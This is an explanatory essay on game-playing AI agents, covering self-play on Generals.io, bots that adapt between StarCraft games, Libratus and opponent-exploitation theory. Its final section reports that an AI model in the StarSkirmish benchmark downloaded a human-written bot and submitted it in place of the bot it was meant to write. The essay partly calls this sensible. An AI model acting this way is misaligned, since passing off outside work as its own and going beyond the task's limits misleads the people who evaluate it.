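From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the same frozen network played on the public Generals.io ladder under two accounts. One of them came first in each of the ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. The agent won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games overall, and 70 percent of its rated games against people rated 100 or above, who are among the best on the site.

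AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder rarely had a chance to study it, but here some people played the agent dozens of times. One account was called L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, so few players can have mistaken it for a person. Straka and colleagues don't say whether players knew that the policy was frozen, but the replays were public throughout.

They also don't report whether the agent's win rate against repeat opponents fell over time. They do separate the two months of games from some later games against the two highest-rated human players, which ran up to 20 September.

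| Opponent | 8 April to 8 June, won–lost | Later games, won–lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 184–65 | 5–2 | 189–67 |
| shimatetsu | 25–17 | 7–1 | 32–18 |

The agent won 72 percent of its games against these two players during the two months and 12 of the 15 games afterwards. These results show no decline in its win rate, but 15 games is a small sample, and the rate could have fallen within the two months. For example, the agent's record against Mithraaaa would still be 184–65 if Mithraaaa had won 40 of the first 199 games and 25 of the last 50.

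The weekly standings are evidence against a large decline. The agent's lead over the best other player was 2.7 points in the first week and 16.8 in the last, though part of the increase may be due to the rating formula, which gives players more points as the uncertainty about their strength falls. Of the 24 opponents with at least ten games in the two months, none won more games than they lost. The closest was KyIe VaIentine, with 9 wins out of 21. If someone had found an easy trick in the first few weeks, other players could have copied it from the replays, and at least one of these opponents would probably have a better record.

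Straka and colleagues have released every replay from the two months with its date, so anyone can settle whether there was a gradual decline by sorting the games against each frequent opponent by time.

### The 2025 agent that attacked too much

An earlier Generals.io agent seemed to show that simple self-play wasn't enough. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained a network to imitate 16,320 human games and then improved it by self-play. With rewards only for winning and losing, it learned to spend most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players who defended well could stop its attacks, much as people had stopped TStarBot1's rush.

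Straka and Schmid first added a reward for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent, and the resulting agent won 72 percent of its games against the agent trained without that reward. They then trained against the three most recent versions instead of one, and this final agent won 70 percent of its games against its predecessor. It reached the top 25 on the ladder but won only about 10 percent of its games against the top five players. In 2026, the newer agent beat it in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure.

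Plain self-play worked much better in 2026, when the agent had far more training, a different network and a random starting point. Its training opponents also behaved differently. In 2025, they always made the move they rated most highly, because Straka and Schmid had found that agents otherwise learned to exploit random mistakes. But an opponent without randomness is predictable, so a narrow plan may be enough to beat it. In 2026, both sides drew their moves at random from the current policy. This change in opponents could explain part of the improvement, but nobody has tested it.

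Straka and colleagues tested the extra reward again, without the reward for castles, in four pairs of smaller training runs. The agents with the extra reward were about 150 Elo points ahead after one day and 90 after two. The final agent trained for about 15 times as many turns as these agents, so the extra reward may only speed up training. But the ratings come from games between the agents, so we can't tell from them whether the agents without the extra reward went through an overly aggressive phase that people could have exploited.

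### Variety inside one policy

These results suggest that a population is unnecessary, but they don't show that diversity is unnecessary. A single network can play a mixed strategy if it learns suitable probabilities and the program draws from them. Ataraxos drew a new arrangement for each game against Niemeijer. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time, and players found its arrangements less predictable than people's.

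The reward for randomness in Ataraxos's arrangement network applies to the complete arrangement, so it directly favours many different starting plans. In the Generals.io agent, the entropy bonus applies to each move, and varied moves don't guarantee varied plans. A bot that chooses between two equally good paths a hundred times in a game could play $2^{100}$ different games and still attack early in all of them. Straka and colleagues don't count the distinct plans their agent uses. They also report no run without the entropy bonus, so we can't tell how much of the agent's robustness comes from it.

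Averaging parameters is an even less direct way to keep variety. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds that it rushes. If one version rushes 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, a policy with the average of their parameters rushes half the time. A real network has millions of parameters that interact, and averaging them doesn't necessarily average the behaviour. Fictitious play avoids this problem by storing each policy whole. The average in Generals.io also loses the influence of older versions within hours, so a plan that disappeared on the second day of training would have almost no effect on it by the seventh.

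Randomness doesn't remove blind spots either, which can go unnoticed for years, as KataGo's did. Neither Sokota and colleagues nor Straka and colleagues report training an adversary against their finished agents. Hundreds of games against experts are good evidence that an agent has no obvious exploitable habit, but much weaker evidence that it has no weakness in unusual positions.

Neither team trained a league for comparison. Their agents show that a league isn't necessary to beat people, but one trained with the same computing power might have produced an agent that was even harder to exploit.

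### How far this carries over to StarCraft II

An entropy bonus can stop an agent from abandoning a plan, but the agent has to find the plan first. In Stratego, all the pieces are on the board from the start, and Generals.io has only one kind of soldier, with castles as its most complicated investment. Plans are harder to find in StarCraft II, where random choices would rarely complete the long series of steps that units such as Mutalisks require. Even in Generals.io, the agent needed an easier version of the game to get started. Moving the bases closer together wouldn't help a StarCraft agent discover late technology, and would probably encourage it to rush.

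Human games can supply these plans, as they did for AlphaStar. Its training penalized moving away from human play, and this penalty works much like the reference policy in DeepNash. In DeepMind's smaller experiments, the penalty raised the main agent's rating by more than both kinds of exploiter combined. A StarCraft agent might therefore not need exploiters if it kept the human games and a well-tuned reward for randomness.

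The available StarCraft comparisons still support using exploiters, which helped AlphaStar, and more varied ones helped TStarBot-X and ROA-Star. But those tests didn't include a lone agent trained with the carefully reduced randomness reward that Ataraxos used. Simulation speed is another obstacle. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to suit problems with fast, accurate simulators. Straka and colleagues wrote a Generals.io simulator that can run over 40 million turns per second on a single graphics processor, but StarCraft II has far more to simulate on each step.

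OpenAI Five did well in its public arena without exploiters, which gives some reason to hope that self-play can work without them in larger games. But it also trained against older versions of itself, in randomized games, and with rewards that OpenAI designed by hand. These may have supplied variety that an agent with only its current self as an opponent and a win/loss reward would have to find on its own.

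## Agents that change their play to suit the opponent

A person can exploit a bot's habit only while the bot keeps it. An agent can watch its opponent and adapt, either during a game or between games, instead of relying entirely on what it learned before release. Bots for StarCraft: Brood War, the expansion to the first StarCraft, have tried both and had more success adapting between games.

### A memory between rounds

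The yearly conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE) hosts the longest-running Brood War contest. In each round, every bot plays every other bot once. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, explains that since 2012 each bot has had one folder to read from and another to write to. A bot can record which opening it used against an opponent and whether it won. After each round, the tournament software copies these notes to the reading folder, so the bot can use them in later rounds.

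ZZZKBot, which won the 2015 CIG contest with a single Zergling rush, had four different one-base rushes by 2017. It kept a win–loss record for each opponent and used handwritten rules to choose a rush based on that record. MegaBot contains three complete older bots and chooses one of them for each game.

These bots face a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler doesn't know which of several machines pays best, and finding out means spending coins on worse ones. A bot has the same problem with its openings. If it always picks the opening with the best record, it may abandon a good one after a single unlucky loss, but if it keeps trying them all equally, it wastes games on openings it already knows are bad.

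### Choosing an opening with UCB1

Facebook's CherryPi chooses its strategy with UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. The letters stand for upper confidence bound. The bot first tries every opening once. After that, it gives each opening $i$ the score

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

and plays the one with the highest score. Here $n_i$ is the number of games in which the bot has used the opening against this opponent, $w_i$ is the number it won, and $n$ is the total number of games with all openings. The first term is the opening's win rate so far. The second is a bonus for openings that the bot has rarely tried, because their true win rate could still be much higher than their record suggests.

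Suppose a bot has played 20 games against one opponent with the three openings from the earlier example.

| Opening | Games | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Greedy | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Safe | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.47 |

Rush has the best record, but the bot plays Greedy next. If Greedy wins, its score stays at about 1.50 and the bot plays it again. If Greedy loses, its score falls to 1.36 and the bot tries Safe.

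With this much exploration, the rule improves the bot's results slowly. Against an opponent who always plays Greedy, Rush wins 80 percent of the time, Greedy 50 percent and Safe 30 percent. If the bot's results stay close to those odds, UCB1 will choose Rush about 75 times in 110 games, Greedy 22 times and Safe 13 times. The bot then wins about 68 percent of its games, compared with 53 percent if it used the openings equally and 80 percent if it always played Rush. Over 20 games, it would win only about 62 percent. A developer can make the bot adapt faster by shrinking the bonus, but this raises the risk that it settles on the wrong opening.

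UCB1 also assumes that each opening's win rate stays the same, which is wrong if the opponent is learning too. MegaBot's rule works better in this case because it moves the estimate for the bot it just used part of the way towards the latest result, so older results gradually count for less. MegaBot usually plays the bot with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random.

Random choices also make the bot harder to predict. UCB1 chooses randomly only when scores tie, so anyone who knows the rule and the record of past games can otherwise calculate its next opening. Someone who had tracked the 20 games in the table would know that Greedy was next and could rush, which beats Greedy 80 percent of the time. Learning between games can therefore replace one predictable habit with a more complicated one. It also does not fix a weakness that all of the bot's openings share.

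### What the tournament records show

In the 2017 AIIDE contest, 28 bots played 110 rounds. Iron, the previous year's winner, led for most of the contest but did not learn from its results, and its win rate slowly fell. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which both chose strategies based on past results, slowly climbed and overtook it around round 85. ZZZKBot won 83.1 percent of its games, PurpleWave 82.5 percent and Iron 81.5 percent.

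The final gap is small, but the percentages include every game from the first round on, so the two learning bots must have been winning clearly more often than Iron in the later rounds. Čertický and colleagues take this to show how important learning is. The timing supports them, because a bot that was simply better would more likely have led from early on. Still, the three bots played different races in different ways, and no version of ZZZKBot without a memory took part for comparison.

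It also took 85 rounds, with one game against each opponent per round. People rarely play a bot that often, and they can change plans after a game or two. Many of the other entrants were easier to learn about than a person would be, because developers could study their source code before the contest. Entrants must publish their code, and the organisers automatically re-entered any bot that had won at least 30 percent of its games the year before, unless its developer sent a new version.

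The 2017–18 Student StarCraft AI Tournament provides a more dramatic example, though with far fewer games. CherryPi lost 3–0 to KillerBot, went through the losers' bracket and met KillerBot again in the final, which it won 4–2. Čertický and colleagues credit the win to what CherryPi had learned from the earlier games. That may be right, but nine games are too few to confirm it, since a best-of-five match between two equally strong bots would end 3–0 a quarter of the time.

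Within a single game, most bots of that period stuck to the plan they started with. Čertický and colleagues describe a person who noticed that a bot's army chased a lone Zergling whenever it came close. The person used the Zergling to lead the army around the map while building up for the final attack. A rule for choosing openings can't prevent this, because the mistake comes after the opening and may occur whichever opening the bot chose.

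### SAIDA's prepared answers

SAIDA, from a team at Samsung, won the AIIDE contest in 2018. According to MIT Technology Review, its developers hand-coded it to choose a strategy based on the opponent's approach. They were working on a reinforcement-learning version, but it wasn't ready in time. Facebook's team came second and a group from China third, both with more modern machine-learning methods.

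If scouting shows which approach the opponent has chosen, a bot with prepared answers can respond in their first game, while a bot using a bandit rule has to lose a few games first. ROA-Star later applied the same idea without handwritten rules by learning to predict what its opponent was building.

The weakness is that somebody has to think of each approach in advance. The developers of a tournament bot can prepare for the other bots, whose code from earlier years is public, but a person may try something that no bot does. It's also unclear how much the prepared answers contributed to SAIDA's win over a field of other bots, because SAIDA may also have fought or managed its economy better. David Churchill, one of the organisers, told MIT Technology Review that bots could beat some amateurs but weren't even close to the top professionals.

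### How Libratus repaired itself overnight

An agent can also use its opponents' play to find its own weaknesses. Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in January 2017 while playing 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. "Heads-up" means one against one, and "no-limit" means players may bet any amount up to all their chips.

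There were too many possible bets for Libratus to prepare a response to each. Before the match, it computed an approximate equilibrium for a version of the game with only certain bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount in the early betting rounds, Libratus treated it as a nearby size from that version. A professional who found an amount for which this worked badly could keep betting it.

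The professionals looked for such amounts. Each night, Libratus picked out bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from the ones it had prepared for. It then computed new responses to them and added these to its strategy, so a gap that the professionals exploited one day might be gone the next.

Libratus identified the situations the professionals were creating, then computed a sound way to play them against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, stress that this procedure was not meant to exploit the professionals' mistakes. The repairs therefore didn't expose Libratus to a new counter, as an attempt to exploit a particular player would have.

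Libratus won by an average of about 15 big blinds (a compulsory bet used as the unit of measurement) per 100 hands, a very large margin. The professionals never played a version without the repairs, so the match doesn't show how much the repairs contributed to that margin. The approach also depends on knowing how to compute a good response once a gap has appeared. KataGo's developers had no equally reliable way to repair its handling of cyclic attacks.

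### Reading an opponent's past hands

Libratus's basic strategy didn't depend on its opponent. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent that adapts to the opponent it is playing. For every decision, its network receives the agent's cards, the betting in the current hand, and a full record of the actions and revealed cards in earlier hands against the same opponent. The network stops learning after training, but its choices still change during a session because the record grows.

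The agent learned with PPO from games against three groups of opponents: a small league of its strongest past versions, a larger store of past versions of all kinds, and handwritten players with fixed, obvious flaws. The handwritten players included a "maniac" that nearly always raises, a "calling station" that always calls and a "folder" that nearly always gives up. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the agent against these flawed players and against others it had never met, such as one that bluffs with weak hands and plays strong ones passively.

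The experiments used two miniature forms of poker, Kuhn poker with three cards and Leduc hold'em with six. The table gives average winnings in Leduc, in big blinds per hand. The last column shows the most a player could win if they knew each opponent's full strategy, averaged over the same opponents.

| Opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem without past hands | AlphaExploitem with past hands | Best response |
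|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 12 new ones | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The two middle columns show results for the same network, with the record of past hands visible in one and hidden in the other. Seeing the record doubled the network's winnings, even against unfamiliar opponents. The agent captured about 72 percent of the possible winnings from the players it had trained against and 60 percent from the new ones. This is good evidence that it recognised general kinds of bad play rather than just memorising eight opponents, although many of the new players were variations on the old ones.

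In Kuhn poker, the record raised the agent's winnings from 0.09 to 0.38 against the training opponents, but only from 0.03 to 0.10 against the new ones. There was less to win from the new opponents because some played close to an equilibrium strategy and one played it exactly.

Equilibrium play can also gain little from bad opponents. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy that Murgoci and colleagues used won nothing on average from either the maniac or the "nit", a player who bets only with the best card. A best response would have won a quarter of a big blind per hand from each.

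To test whether this ability made AlphaExploitem weaker overall, Murgoci and colleagues had it play against the equilibrium strategy. In Leduc poker, it lost slightly but came close to breaking even. They conclude that it can exploit weak players without becoming a worse player in general.

This test gives little support for that conclusion, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't look for weaknesses. In Kuhn poker, the maniac and the nit also break even against it, though both are easy to exploit. A better test would measure how much AlphaExploitem loses to a best response, or to someone who pretends to be a maniac for thirty hands and then stops, but Murgoci and colleagues report neither. Only one of their 34 test players changes its style during a session, a Kuhn player that switches between maniac and folder every 50 hands. AlphaExploitem did train against past versions of itself that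 could adapt, which may have made its play more cautious.

### The risk of leaving equilibrium

The game of Rush, Greedy and Safe shows how such a trap works. A bot starts with the equilibrium mix, and a person plays Greedy in every game. The person still wins half of the games on average, because every plan breaks even against that mix. After a while, the bot adapts to the Greedy play by switching to Rush. The person then switches to Safe and wins 80 percent of the games until the bot adapts again.

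The bot can also misjudge an opponent who isn't trying to fool it. Someone who plays the equilibrium mix will pick Greedy at least six times in about 13 percent of ten-game runs, and a bot that judges by such a run will mistake them for a greedy player.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model $q$ with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the agent most. It then chooses the mix $p$ that maximizes

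$$\lambda\,p^\top A q+(1-\lambda)\min_{q'}p^\top A q'.$$

This gives equilibrium play when $\lambda=0$ and a best response to the model when $\lambda=1$. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any $\lambda$ in between, no other strategy with equal or lower exploitability does better against the model.

If the bot models its opponent as playing Greedy in 60 percent of games and Rush and Safe in 20 percent each, the best mix depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

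| $\lambda$ | Rush / Greedy / Safe | Win rate if the model is right | Win rate in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.625 | 25% / 37.5% / 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.625 to 0.781 | 62.5% / 37.5% / 0% | 56.75% | 38.75% |
| Above 0.781 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 62% | 20% |

The middle mix gets a little over half of the available gain, 6.75 of 12 points, for three-eighths of the risk, 11.25 of 30 points. It does this by dropping Safe, which does badly against greedy opponents, and keeping Greedy as protection against an opponent who switches to Safe. A bot that is fairly confident in its model should use this mix. If its model is weaker, the risk isn't worth taking, and the bot should stay at equilibrium.

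Choosing $\lambda$ is the hard part. A bot could raise it as evidence accumulates, but a patient opponent can supply misleading evidence. The calculation also requires an accurate table of how each plan does against every other, including plans nobody has used yet. For a game like StarCraft, developers can only estimate this table from the agents they have.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that an agent can exploit an opponent without risking a result below the value of the game over a whole series, but only if the opponent makes mistakes that lose even against equilibrium play. They call such mistakes gifts. The agent tracks its gains from gifts and, in each game, risks no more than what remains of them.

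The game with three plans has no gifts, since Rush, Greedy and Safe all break even against the equilibrium mix. The bot's account never rises above zero, so it can't safely leave equilibrium even if its opponent seems to favor Greedy. Adding a fourth plan, an attack with workers alone, makes gifts possible. This plan wins only 20 percent of the time against any of the others, so if the opponent tries it once against the equilibrium mix, the bot's account gains 30 points. The bot can then safely play Rush in the next game, because even if the opponent answers with Safe, the bot loses exactly those 30 points. If the opponent plays Greedy instead, the account grows by another 30 and the bot can continue.

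The account records expected results, not actual wins, so a lucky win doesn't allow the bot to take more risks. An opponent who sets a trap can take back, on average, no more than their earlier mistakes gave away. This is a strong guarantee, but a skilled player may make few such mistakes, and the agent needs an exact equilibrium to identify them, which nobody has for StarCraft.

### Language models that revise their bots

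Since September 2026, a project called StarSkirmish has had language models write Brood War bots and revise them after practice games. This adaptation happens during development, because each finished bot's code stays fixed during its test games. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), by the project's creator, Kai McPheeters, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied at the top of ten models in the first version.

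On 2 October, StarSkirmish showed a live contest between those two models and Pluto, a human-written bot. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra struggled for much of the day. It then downloaded Stardust, a Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and entered it in place of its own bot. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that McPheeters considered Stardust the best human-written bot. Since the models were supposed to write their own bots, McPheeters restored GPT-6 Astra's earlier code "so its not contaminated" and let the model continue. A few hours later, McPheeters said that the model could now beat top-tier bots.

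The model sensibly replaced a losing strategy with a stronger one instead of continuing to polish it, but this is weak evidence that it could work out why its bot had lost and write a counter-strategy. The later improvement would be better evidence, but neither account gives any scores for it. Restoring the code also wouldn't remove anything the model had read in Stardust's source, and neither account mentions whether McPheeters restarted the model too.

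The next version of the benchmark, which McPheeters (2026) describes in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, prevented such downloads by cutting off internet access. Nine models each had one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++, starting from a bot that could only mine. They could play practice games, read summaries of them and change their code. McPheeters ran each model five times and had every finished bot play 18 games against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots.

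GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were nearly tied for third, winning between 37 and 39 percent of their games. Against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, GPT-6 Astra won only 7 percent of its games. This seems to conflict with the statement made after the live contest, but the model had longer to work on its bot for that contest, and "top-tier" in the statement may have referred to other opponents.

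The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. The two leading models and Gemini 4 Argon started playing these opponents early, while their own bots were still losing. Three other models rarely or never played them. This fits the idea that losses to strong opponents help a model find what to fix. But with only nine models, the pattern could also arise because models that program better get a working bot sooner and have more time to practise. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. To separate these explanations, McPheeters would have to give the same model different practice opponents.

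The 13 test opponents were also the practice opponents, so a model that learned to beat those particular bots would score well even if its own bot had only one plan, just as TStarBot1 scored well against the built-in AI it had trained on. None of the benchmark games were against people, and McPheeters doesn't report how many different openings the finished bots used.
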